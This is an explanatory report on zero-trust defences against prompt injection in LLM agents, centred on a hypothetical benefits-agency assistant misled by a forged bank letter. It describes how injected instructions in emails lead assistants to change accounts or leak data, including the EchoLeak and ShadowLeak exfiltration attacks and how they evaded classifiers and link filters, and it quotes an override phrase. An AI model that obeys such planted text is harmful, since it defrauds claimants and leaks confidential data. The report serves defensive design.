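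The agency could authenticate the claimant as well as the assistant. It could require her to log in and confirm the new account number, and the decision point could refuse any change she had not confirmed. The forged letter would then fail even if the model treated it as genuine. This applies zero trust to the person whose authority the assistant is supposed to be using, and for this attack it is a much better check than any examination of the assistant. It only works where the organisation can identify such a person. NIST's tenets are not meant for anonymous members of the public, and an agent that summarises web pages cannot ask their authors to log in.

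### The six German-French principles

*Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, by BSI and ANSSI, therefore covers more than access checks. It sets out six principles that apply at the application level and do not prescribe particular technologies. Each principle comes with risk scenarios and specific countermeasures, according to *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, a presentation by a BSI specialist (Kühn, 2025). The table compares the six principles with the version of zero trust in SP 800-207. This comparison does not come from BSI or ANSSI.

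| Principle | Nearest equivalent in SP 800-207 | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | The core of the approach, for software as well as people | An agent may act on the words of someone whose permissions are much narrower than its own |
| Input and output restrictions | None among the seven tenets | The content of a message matters as well as its sender |
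| Sandboxing | An optional design that shields approved programs from a compromised computer | The computer also needs shielding from the program |
| Monitoring, reporting and controlling | Continuous monitoring of devices, network traffic and access requests | Prompts and tool calls matter too, since a healthy server can run a misled model |
| Threat intelligence | Reports of new malware and software flaws, which inform access decisions | An attack may consist of ordinary prose, with no malicious file to recognise |
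| Awareness | None among the seven tenets | Staff need to know that a fluent answer may be the result of manipulation |

Input and output restrictions are the largest addition. A conventional access check determines whether a sender may submit a document and whether a program may call a function. It does not check whether the document contains an instruction aimed at the program, because conventional software would not follow one. Awareness is less new than it appears in the table, because the Bundesregierung also wants the people responsible for federal systems to be trained in zero trust. But that training covers how to run the architecture, while users of an LLM system have to judge its output.

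In NIST's version of sandboxing, the organisation has vetted the program inside the sandbox and worries about the machine around it. With an agent, particularly one that writes and runs code, the main worry is the program itself.

These principles give the agency several more chances to stop the forged letter. A filter might detect the planted instruction before the model reads it. A restriction on outputs might block a change that lacks the claimant's confirmation. Monitoring might reveal that three claimants' payments have started going to the same account. A caseworker who knew about the attack might check the account history before sending a reassuring reply. Sandboxing would help little here, because the assistant does the damage with a tool it is allowed to use.

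Some of these measures will sometimes fail, so it makes sense to use several. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* quotes BSI as saying there is "no single bullet proof solution" to such attacks. According to Privacy Daily, the joint paper says that zero trust can protect LLM applications "to a degree", and that some risk may remain even when an organisation follows all the principles.

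The agencies stress human oversight when they summarise the paper, although it does not have a principle of its own. ANSSI mentions human supervision of critical decisions, along with limited access rights and transparent decision-making. Kühn warns against blindly trusting a model's outputs and advises against fully autonomous operation without human oversight.

### Whether the name still fits

The German-French list of "zero trust" measures includes filters, sandboxes, staff training and human supervision, so the term may now exclude little. Most of the list could equally be called defence in depth. The May 2026 guidance recommends nearly all the same measures without using the term to organise them.

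One defence of the name is that zero trust was always a combination of measures. BSI said in 2023 that many of its elements, such as least privilege and dividing a network into small segments, were long-established recommendations, and that combining them around the protection of data was new. On this view, adding input filters for a new kind of software continues the same project. *Designing Prompt Injection-Resilient LLMs*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also extends the slogan "never trust, always verify" to a model's outputs, which people or programs should check before anything relies on them.

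But in 2023 the BSI combined these elements to establish, for every access to data, whether there was strong enough evidence to allow it. An access check can refuse a request because a required proof is missing, whereas a filter that looks for suspicious wording has no such proof to check and can only estimate whether a text is an attack. Calling both "verification" hides a difference that matters when deciding how far to rely on them. It also makes the "zero trust" label less useful to buyers. The BSI was already complaining that year that people used the term inconsistently and that products sold under it provided only part of what the full architecture required.

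The term "zero trust" still accurately describes one part of the design, the independent decision point that treats each tool call as a request it can reject. The other measures are worth having, but an organisation could install all of them and still let the model's output go straight to the payment system. If the benefits agency asks a supplier whether its assistant follows zero trust, it should therefore also ask which component can reject a change of bank account and what evidence that component requires before approving one.

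## Identity, authentication and permissions

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. When the casework assistant sends the payment system a request to change an account, authentication confirms that the request comes from the assistant, and authorisation determines whether the assistant may change that account. A policy decision point needs both. A caseworker who has logged in correctly is authenticated but still not authorised to open a colleague's personnel file.

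### Whose rights an agent uses

An agent can act under its own identity or on behalf of a user. An agent with its own identity has an account, as other programs do, and the same permissions no matter who prompts it. This suits tasks that no user starts manually, such as sorting email overnight, but anyone who can influence the agent can use all of its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read all meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's.

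An agent acting on a user's behalf presents evidence of both its own identity and the user's, and other systems limit it to what that user may do. This would have helped in the guidance's scenario about an agent that installs security patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group prompted the agent to delete firewall logs, and the agent's own permissions allowed the deletion.

Acting on someone's behalf is different from impersonating them. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes a common deployment in which a person installs an agent on their own computer and runs it under their own account. The agent then has all of that person's access, and its actions appear in the logs as that person's. If the casework assistant ran this way, every account change it made would appear to be a caseworker's.

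### Shared accounts and long-lived keys

Suppose the payment system has one account called "integration", which the assistant shares with a nightly reporting program and a contractor's test script. The account must have every right that any of its users needs, so the reporting program can change bank details and the assistant can export everyone's payment history. If a claimant's money goes missing, the log shows only that "integration" changed her account. If the agency suspects the assistant, it cannot block the assistant's access without also stopping the reports.

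The key to such an account tends to stay in use for years, because replacing it means updating every program that holds a copy. The key is often an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to another service. NIST notes that an API key does not prove identity and usually gives broad access to the service. Developers also leave copies in configuration files and logs. Anyone who finds a copy can do whatever the account can do until somebody replaces the key.

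Auditing also fails when an attacker steals an assistant's identity, because the attacker's requests look like the assistant's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that detection tools look for departures from normal behaviour, so they may miss an attacker using a trusted agent's identity until something clearly abnormal happens.

### The Five Eyes measures

The May 2026 guidance recommends several measures to replace the shared account. The request to change a claimant's bank details shows how they work together.

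Each agent gets a distinct cryptographic identity. The agency creates a linked public and private key for the agent and signs a certificate that ties the public key to the agent's name. The harness keeps the private key. To check the name, another system sends a random number, the harness signs it with the private key, and the system verifies the signature with the public key. The private key should stay out of the context window, since an attacker may induce the model to reveal any text it can read.

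The agency enters the assistant in a registry of known agents, with its key and authorised role, and other systems refuse any agent or key not listed there. The guidance also recommends periodically comparing the registry with the agents that are running. This can reveal a test copy that a developer forgot to switch off, or a key whose agent no longer exists.

When the assistant connects to the payment system, each authenticates the other through mutual TLS, an extended use of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Both present certificates, whereas on the ordinary web only the site does. The payment system can then confirm that it is connected to the assistant, and an imitation payment system cannot collect claimants' details. Mutual TLS does not ensure non-repudiation, meaning that a party cannot later deny what it sent, although the guidance claims it does. The two sides protect their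 messages with shared keys, so a saved copy of the exchange does not prove which of them wrote a message. Such proof requires a signature on the command itself, which the guidance recommends separately.

A certificate proves identity but doesn't grant access. The harness gets access through a short-lived credential, usually a token, which is a signed statement of what its holder may do and until when. To handle one email, the harness might receive a token that allows a change to one claimant's account within five minutes. The agencies want credentials to expire when the job is complete, so a token found in a log the next day would no longer work. They also want organisations to issue credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed. NIST also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a protocol that ties a token to a private key, so that a thief would need both.

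Short token lifetimes do not protect against an attacker who can make new tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

The agent must supply a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. The payment system sends a new random number for each change, so an attacker cannot replay an earlier exchange. The guidance adds attestation, in which the agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code.

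Agents must not change their own privileges. The assistant's permissions belong in the policy engine, where the assistant cannot edit them. Otherwise the forged bank letter could instruct the assistant to grant itself a missing right and then use it. Because the guidance puts this ban in the same sentence as a remark about expiry timers, a lenient reader could conclude that an agent may raise its own privileges temporarily, which would defeat the purpose of the ban.

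None of these checks would stop the forged letter if the policy allows the assistant to change accounts. They establish which agent is making a request, but the agency also needs to know who wrote the text that prompted it.

### Lowering rights to match the source

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C quotes a rule that a model should have no more privileges than a party while it is processing that party's information. The rule comes from a discussion on the social network X between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista.

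The NCSC paper gives no formula, but the rule combines easily with the limits on the agent and the user:

effective rights = agent's rights ∩ user's rights ∩ rights allowed to the least trusted source in context

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so a right remains only if it is in all three sets. Ordinary code can calculate the result before each tool call if it tracks which sources have contributed to the context window. A new source can remove rights but not add them.

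The phrase "least trusted" only makes sense if sources can be ranked, and sometimes they cannot be. If the context window contains emails from two claimants who may each see only their own record, neither claimant is less trusted than the other. The safe approach is to give the assistant only the rights that all the sources share, which would prevent it from opening either record.

### The assistant before and after an attachment

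In the agency's first version, an incoming email starts the assistant, so a stranger's text is present from the beginning and no user's rights limit what it does. Suppose instead that a caseworker starts each job by entering a case number, and the email and its attachment stay closed until the model requests them. The table lists who has each right and which rights apply before and after the assistant opens the forged letter.

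| Right | Assistant | Caseworker | Unverified sender | In effect before | In effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Save a draft reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Look up a record in the caseworker's caseload | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Look up any other record | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Change an account in the caseload | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
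| Change any other account | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Send a reply | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The column for the unverified sender shows which functions the agency has decided a stranger's words may influence. A stranger has no login and cannot save a draft themselves. But the agency accepts that their words may influence both functions, because the handbook is not secret and a caseworker checks every draft.

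Before the assistant opens the letter, its effective rights are to search the handbook, save a draft, look up a caseload record and change a caseload account. The only sources at that point are the system prompt and the caseworker, so the third set removes nothing, although the caseworker's own limits already exclude other people's cases. After the assistant opens the letter, it can only search the handbook and save a draft. If text in the letter leads the model to call the bank-details tool, the call fails.

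The assistant also loses most of its usefulness. It can no longer look up when a payment is due, which many claimants write to ask about, compare the account number in a letter with the one on file, or process a genuine change of bank. It can still draft a general explanation of the rules, but the caseworker has to look up everything specific to the claimant. This happens in nearly every case, because the body of an email has the same effect as an attachment.

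The agency might try to keep more functions by having the assistant look up the record before opening the email. The payment date would then already be in the context window, but so would the claimant's address and account number, which an injected instruction could get the model to include in a reply to an impostor. The formula restricts new tool calls but not the use of information the model has already read. It would be safer for the assistant to leave a gap in the draft for the caseworker to fill in after checking who sent the email.

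Authenticating the claimant restores much more. If she logs in and sends her message through the agency's website, the agency can allow her text to trigger a look-up of her own record, and perhaps a change to her own account. Her attachment is harder to trust, because she may have innocently uploaded a letter from a fraudster. The least trusted source is then the fraudster, whom the agency cannot identify. Even a case record contains text that claimants supplied, such as their addresses. The rule therefore works only as well as the agency can trace where each piece of text came from. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list tracking these origins among the areas they want to explore.

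### Delegation to sub-agents

If the assistant passes its handbook searches to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should have its own identity and a grant that covers only those searches and ends when they do. In general, a sub-agent should have only rights that its parent holds at that moment, and its grant should expire no later than the parent's. In this example, the caseworker has five rights, the assistant has four while working for her, and the sub-agent has one.

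The Five Eyes guidance asks organisations to narrow privileges for each sub-task and to revoke elevated rights as soon as the sub-task ends. It also calls for recorded grant chains, which show who gave which right to whom. If a sub-agent changed an account, an investigator could follow the chain back to the assistant and the caseworker. NIST describes Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to pass this information along a chain of people and agents while reducing the rights at each step.

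Each agent in the chain also has to pass on where its information came from. If a sub-agent reads the forged letter and returns a summary, the summary may repeat the planted instruction. If the assistant then trusted the summary because a known agent wrote it, the assistant would regain the rights that the formula had removed. The same problem arises when an assistant that has read the letter instructs a sub-agent with wider access.

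### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

In the guidance's procurement scenario, an agent approves purchases and corresponds with vendors. The scenario has five stages, and different measures would have taken effect at each.

| Stage | Measure that would have intervened | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation grants broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews it only at deployment | Rights limited to each task, with expiry dates that force a new decision | The agent still needs to approve some payments |
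| Other agents come to trust its actions | Signed commands and grant chains, which recipients check before acting | A properly signed command may rest on false information |
| An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow | A separate identity with few rights for the tool, and attestation of its code | Unmodified code can still pass on hostile text |
| The attacker uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments | Short-lived credentials and fresh proofs against theft; the privilege-drop rule against manipulation | The rule fails if the system loses track of the text's source |
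| The audit log looks legitimate | Grant chains that record the tool's part in the request | Investigators may learn of it only after the money has gone |

The scenario is vague about the fourth stage, which decides the outcome. The attacker "inherits" the agent's privileges, which could mean stealing its credentials. But the attacker also issues carefully crafted requests, which suggests manipulating the agent without obtaining its credentials. The cryptographic measures work well against theft, because a stolen token soon expires and the thief cannot sign a fresh challenge without the private key.

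Those measures do very little against manipulation, because the agent signs everything itself. This is a clear case of the confused deputy problem. Under the privilege-drop rule, the agent loses the right to approve payments once output from a minor tool without that right enters its context window. It would also lose that right after reading an honest vendor's email. The organisation would then have to approve payments by some other route, and the agent would mostly prepare approvals instead of handling them as intended.

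### Whether organisations can keep this up

Fine-grained rights take work to maintain. The casework assistant is a single agent with four tools, yet its table contains 21 decisions about who may do what, and someone has to revisit them whenever the work changes. Deutsche Telekom's *Zero Trust Identity Management for AI Agents*, a white paper from a company that sells such services, describes the problem on a larger scale. Some agents exist for less than five minutes, and a supervisor agent may control dozens of others. When thousands request identities at once, the systems that issue certificates and evaluate policies become bottlenecks. Withdrawing a compromised identity can take hours or days.

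The company recommends automation with SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and its companion software SPIRE. This makes credentials easy to issue and replace, but people still have to decide what each agent may do. When they run out of time, they are likely to grant too many permissions, as the organisation in the procurement scenario did. A benefits agency can manage twenty-one decisions for one assistant, but with a hundred agents it would probably have to group them into standard roles, and some would get rights they did not need.

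Nobody can list in advance everything an open-ended task will require. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable at deployment, but they don't answer the question. One approach is to start with few rights and let the agent request more. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to existing access standards, would let the agent request permission for one specific change instead of general access to the payment system. But a rule or a person still has to judge each request. A rule can do so only if somebody foresaw the situation, and people who receive too many requests start approving them out of habit.

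This objection is stronger for programming or research than for the benefits agency, which can list what a reply to a claimant involves. It also weakens the case for using an agent, because the Five Eyes agencies recommend agents only for low-risk tasks. An organisation that cannot work out which permissions a task needs can hardly be confident that the task is low-risk.

Existing identity standards were designed for people and fixed programs. A person who logs in can explain afterwards what she meant to do. A fixed program follows the same instructions every time, so proof that its code is unmodified is good evidence of how it will behave. That proof is much weaker evidence for an agent, which may act quite differently after reading a different email. The OpenID Foundation (2026), the body behind a widely used login standard, told NIST in March that users and agents expect fine-grained results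 from identity infrastructure that is still maturing.

NIST is more confident in its August post. It argues that the worst current practices are old mistakes, and that organisations can already use established standards such as OAuth 2.0 to issue short-lived, tightly limited tokens. This argument is persuasive for shared accounts and static keys, but less so for a genuine agent that acts on text written by a stranger, because none of the standards in the post records which text in a context window led to a tool call.

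### Work on agent identity in 2026

NIST's project on the subject belongs to its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which opened the project in February, consists largely of questions, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. In industry, the Coalition for Secure AI published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) on 20 March as part of its series on secure design.

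On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced the final version of its guidelines on protecting access tokens. They cover how long tokens last, how to revoke them and how to prevent the reuse of stolen ones. According to Help Net Security, they apply to automated services as well as people and divide responsibilities between cloud providers and customers. For example, the provider protects the signing keys and the customer reviews permissions. A benefits agency that rented its assistant from a cloud company would therefore still have to decide what the assistant may do.

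*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, is the most specific text on agents and sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. To prevent confused deputy problems, an organisation has to combine delegation, least privilege and deterministic access decisions, and separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try.

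NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide. By mid-November, the project had published a summary of the comments and was still collecting feedback, according to its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

The February paper left external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial work, but the October tenets also cover consumer uses. Consumer uses matter to the benefits agency as soon as claimants have their own agents. NIST warns that when a person has shared a password with an agent, an organisation may be unable to tell the two apart. A claimant's agent could read the forged bank letter, log in with her password and confirm the fraudster's account number, and the agency's identity check would succeed.

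## Restrictions on what enters and leaves the model

Permissions determine which tools the casework assistant can use, but they do not control what it reads or writes. Some safeguards on what it reads and writes are probabilistic, so they make a bad outcome less likely but do not rule it out. They include a filter that scores emails for signs of an attack, a model trained to prioritize the developer's instructions, and markers that show the model which text came from outside. Other safeguards are deterministic, which means they are rules in ordinary code that apply the same way whatever the model outputs. The draft editor might delete every link, or the payment system might accept a new account number only from a form that the claimant completes after logging in.

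A programmer can check a rule in code by reading it, which nobody can do with a trained filter. But a rule covers only what it specifies, so one that deletes every link won't stop a forged account number. David C advises designers to focus on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, not just on keeping malicious text away from the model.

### Checking text on the way in

Source labelling comes first because other controls depend on it. The harness records where each piece of text came from, such as the system prompt, a caseworker, a logged-in claimant or an unverified email. Ordinary code can then act on the label, as the rule about lowering privileges requires. The model may ignore a label that appears only in the prompt.

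Validation checks the form of an input. WithSecure's *LLM Application Security Canvas v2.3*, a checklist from a security company, includes limits on length, format, language and character set. The agency could refuse compressed archives and discard text invisible to a human reader, such as white letters on a white page. These checks would catch the instruction that the job applicant hid in a CV, but not the paragraph planted in the forged bank letter if it was in plain sight.

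Filters examine the content of messages. A deny list blocks known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", but David C warns against relying on one because attackers have endless ways to rephrase. A classifier, which is more flexible, is a second model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each message so that the harness can block those above a threshold.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a classifier can fail. A furniture shop uses one to reject questions unrelated to furniture. If a customer asks about a sofa and adds an unrelated request to the same message, the classifier may let both through because it has to give one verdict on the whole message.

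A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more genuine mail. If the agency receives 2,000 emails a day and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of them, 20 claimants a day wait longer for an answer. The error rate might well be higher, because claimants' emails often contain phrases like "please change" and "send it to", which also appear in attacks.

### Marking untrusted text

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) proposed marking outside text so that the model can recognise it, instead of trying to remove attacks from it. They tested three ways of marking the text. In each, the system prompt describes the marking and tells the model not to obey anything inside the marked text.

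One test used 1,000 documents containing variations of a simple attack, an instruction to the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. Without protection, the attack succeeded more than half the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023. Adding a warning to the system prompt made almost no difference to the success rate.

| Method | Change to the outside text | Attack success with GPT-3.5-Turbo | Main weakness |
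|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | A symbol before and after it | About half the unprotected rate | An attacker who knows the symbols can write them too |
| Datamarking | A marker in place of every space | 3.1% in summaries, 8.0% in question answering | An attack written without spaces contains no markers |
| Encoding | All of it converted to base64, a standard code for representing data as letters and digits | 0.0% in summaries, 1.8% in question answering | Weaker models misread the encoded text |

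Datamarking did not reduce the model's performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well. The best figures in the table are therefore hard to interpret, because a model that has trouble reading encoded text may also fail to read the attack.

The attack was also much cruder than the forged bank letter. Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it completely replaced the model's task, so a model that summarised the document properly but also mentioned the keyword was considered to have resisted. A fraudster wants a similar mixed result, in which the model replies normally to the claimant and makes one extra tool call.

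Hines and colleagues recommend assuming that attackers have seen the system prompt, and therefore choosing a new random marker for every request. An attacker has about one chance in 780 million of guessing a marker of five characters drawn from a set of 60. This makes the marker hard to forge, but the model may still obey an instruction that carries the correct one.

They also admit that they do not clearly understand why the method works. Google's later tests on its Gemini models, reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), suggest that inserting markers works mainly by breaking up the tokens in phrases that trigger the model, and would probably work less well for attacks in some languages. If so, the markers make certain phrases harder for the model to recognise but do not teach it which text to distrust, and an attacker can look for other phrases.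 Adaptive attacks defeated similar defences in the study described earlier.

IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* describes a related marking method called "structured queries", developed at UC Berkeley. Software puts instructions and data into separate special formats, and developers train the model to read them. In early tests, the method greatly reduced some attacks, but it is harder to apply to open-ended chatbots.

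Hines and colleagues compare the underlying problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as voices. Callers learned to imitate the tones and make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, but current language models have no obvious equivalent.

### BSI's guide to evasion attacks

In November 2025, BSI published a guide to "evasion attacks", its term for inputs that make a running model bypass its restrictions, including prompt injections and jailbreaks. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a notice from a German crime-prevention body, explains that BSI collected the guide's countermeasures from public sources and checked that each already existed in some tool or software library. BSI does not claim the list is complete, and it warns that each measure's value depends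 heavily on the individual case.

*BSI*, Hussain's summary on the blog of the IT company ayedo, describes four levels of countermeasure. At the model level, developers filter inputs and outputs, separate instructions from data in the prompt, and train the model to resist attacks. At the data and execution level, they isolate processes and apply least privilege. At the external interaction level, they choose a secure architecture and minimise the actions that the model can trigger. The organisation is responsible for the fourth level, which includes labelling the model's output, keeping the basis of its decisions traceable, and preparing for incidents.

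According to BSI's announcement, quoted by Security Affairs, the measures can "make attacks more difficult or reduce potential damage". Most measures at the model level make attacks more difficult, and whether they work depends on what the attacker tries. Restricting the available actions reduces the damage even when an attack succeeds.

According to Hussain, the guide also suggests a baseline of minimising the model's actions, labelling data and actions with the reasons for them, and structuring prompts. Only the limit on actions could have stopped the forged letter with certainty. Structured prompts might have stopped it, and the labels would mainly have helped staff work out afterwards what had happened. The Decoder quotes BSI's warning that no single solution is bullet-proof. That is fair, but agencies should not treat every item on the checklist as equally weak.

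### A hundred attempts

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of getting past a filter. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and n is the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter lets through 1% of attacks, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total risk at 1%, an agency would need a filter that let through only one attack in 10,000.

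The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent (the result of one does not change the odds for another), but real attempts rarely are. If a fraudster sends the same email 100 times and the filter always gives the same text the same score, either every copy passes or none does, so the chance of at least one success stays at 1%. A fraudster who learns from each failure and rewrites the email may do better than 63%.

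The earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface show how large the effect can be. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would make at least one success in 200 attempts almost certain, but the measured rate without safeguards was 78.6%. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts helped less in those scenarios.

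Agencies also should not assume that combined defences fail independently. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss only 0.01% if their errors were unrelated. But if both filters are language models trained on similar examples, they may well miss the same malicious email. An agency that buys a second filter should test both on the same attacks and count how many get past both.

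### Text that other programs act on

The German-French paper advises against blindly trusting the outputs and automated actions of an LLM system that an attacker may have compromised, Privacy Daily reports. This applies to software as well as people. After a model reads a stranger's email, the email may influence anything the model writes. A browser that displays that output may run a script in it, and a database that receives it may execute a command in it.

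ANSSI gives the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the body of an email that the AI system generates. It also warns about malicious links in content that a system produces for another application. The receiving program should therefore treat the model's text like text typed by an anonymous website visitor.

Output validation does this with rules. WithSecure recommends accepting only expected formats, strictly checking the value of each field, and blocking links, scripts and images unless an allow list permits them. An allow list accepts only what is listed, so its author does not have to predict each new attack. For the casework assistant, code could check that a new account number has the right length and check digits. That would catch typing errors, but a fraudster's real account number would also pass.

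Output can also carry information out of the organisation. A web address can contain extra text after the site's name, and opening the link sends that text to the site. Many programs load images automatically, so the reader may not need to click anything. If a model puts a claimant's payment history into the address of an image, displaying its answer in such a program sends the history to whoever runs the site.

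Data can also leave through tool arguments, the values that the model supplies with a call. If an outside company ran the handbook search, a search query that included the claimant's account number would disclose it to that company. A draft reply could also contain data that the caseworker cannot see, written in invisible characters. Ordinary code can remove those characters and reject search queries that contain account numbers, but it cannot recognise every way of disguising a number in a sentence.

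### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security discovered a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. They reported it privately, and it became known as EchoLeak. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot followed the instructions and put confidential information into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

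*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attack on Copilot got past each of Microsoft's safeguards. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but it missed the attacker's email because it was worded like an ordinary business request to a person. Software removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only one of the usual ways of writing them. A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched material from other addresses on request.

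The classifier was a probabilistic control, and a carefully worded email unsurprisingly got past it. The link remover and the allow list were deterministic and worked as written, but their rules were incomplete. The Teams service was itself a confused deputy, because it used its approved status to make a request that the browser would have blocked.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports no known use of the flaw against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

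Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing data theft in a production system. This claim is too broad, because the theft was the researchers' own demonstration, and others had already demonstrated data theft in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw reported in February 2024, in which a hostile email led Copilot to hide inbox data in a link. EchoLeak's real novelty was that it worked without the user clicking, which the earlier attack required.

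One of their proposed remedies is also weaker than they suggest. They recommend a "hard separation" between trusted and untrusted text, and one way they propose to achieve it is to put tags around external content and instruct the model not to obey what is inside. This method, called delimiting, was the least effective of the three that Microsoft's researchers had tested. It doesn't create a hard separation, because that requires enforcement by code outside the model.

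Removing the route is more reliable. *Trust No AI* notes that Amazon fixed a similar problem in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. The benefits agency could store drafts as plain text and use its own code to add links from a short list of official pages.

A rule in the user's browser would not stop a request sent from somewhere else. In the ShadowLeak attack, a hostile email led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to collect inbox data and visit a web address containing that data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the agent ran on the provider's servers, so the theft might not have appeared in any records on the user's side. The attack succeeded in every repeated test.

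### Designs that limit an injection's effects

David C recommends two papers from 2025 on preventing such damage through a system's architecture. In the first, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zürich introduced a system called CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues later set out six design patterns and applied them to ten hypothetical applications. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current class of language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern restricts what an agent can do.

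The guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Select the wrong action from the set | Requests that the developers did not foresee |
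| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a call, such as the text of an email | Tasks where the next step depends on what the data contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own document | Tasks that do not divide into separate documents |
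| Dual LLM | A privileged model calls the tools, and a quarantined model reads the outside text | Falsify what the quarantined model returns | Decisions that require the privileged model to see the text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and ordinary code runs it | Falsify the data that passes through the program | Tasks too unpredictable to write down as a program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes the answer | Influence the step before the deletion | Answers that depend on the exact wording of the request |

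CaMeL uses the code-then-execute pattern, which extends the dual-LLM idea. Suppose a caseworker opens a case and asks for a reply telling the claimant when her next payment is due.

1. The privileged model receives the caseworker's request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a short program that looks up the record, takes the payment date, extracts the claimant's preferred form of address from her email and saves a draft.
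2. Ordinary code runs the program one line at a time.
3. To find the form of address, the program sends the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The code stores the answer as a named value, and the privileged model never reads it.
4. The code inserts the stored values into the draft and saves it.

If the email contains an instruction to change the claimant's bank account, the quarantined model may return something absurd as a form of address. But it has no tool to call, and the program has no line that changes an account. The program also specifies where each value comes from and where it goes, so code can apply rules about the movement of data. For example, a rule might forbid sending anything from a case record to an address that is not on file.

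This protects the sequence of actions much better than it protects their content. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent emails a user's schedule to his boss. A hostile calendar entry cannot change the recipient or add another tool call, but it can rewrite the message.

They also assume that outside data should rarely determine which actions an email assistant takes, because its user has already told it what to do. In the benefits agency's first version, however, the claimant's email determines what the assistant should do, so there would be no basis for a plan made before anyone reads the email.

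### A redesigned casework assistant

The action-selector pattern suits the agency better because claimants mostly make the same few requests. In the redesigned version, the model has no tools. It reads the email and its attachments and returns one of four values: "payment date", "change of account", "question about rules" or "other". Ordinary code rejects any other output and carries out a fixed procedure for each value.

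For "payment date", code looks up the date and inserts it into a standard reply, addressed to the email address on the claimant's record rather than the sender's. For "change of account", the standard reply asks the claimant to log in and enter her new details. The code never copies an account number from an email or attachment. For "question about rules", a model drafts an answer from the email and the handbook, without access to case records. For "other", the email goes to a caseworker, who also checks and sends all the drafts.

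Suppose the forged bank letter completely controls the model that reads it. The most it can do is make the model choose the wrong one of four values. If the model chooses "change of account", the real claimant gets an unexpected request to log in, which may alert her to the fraud. The agency moves no payment and releases no record. The fraudster gains nothing from the injection, because an ordinary email asking to change banks would have had the same result.

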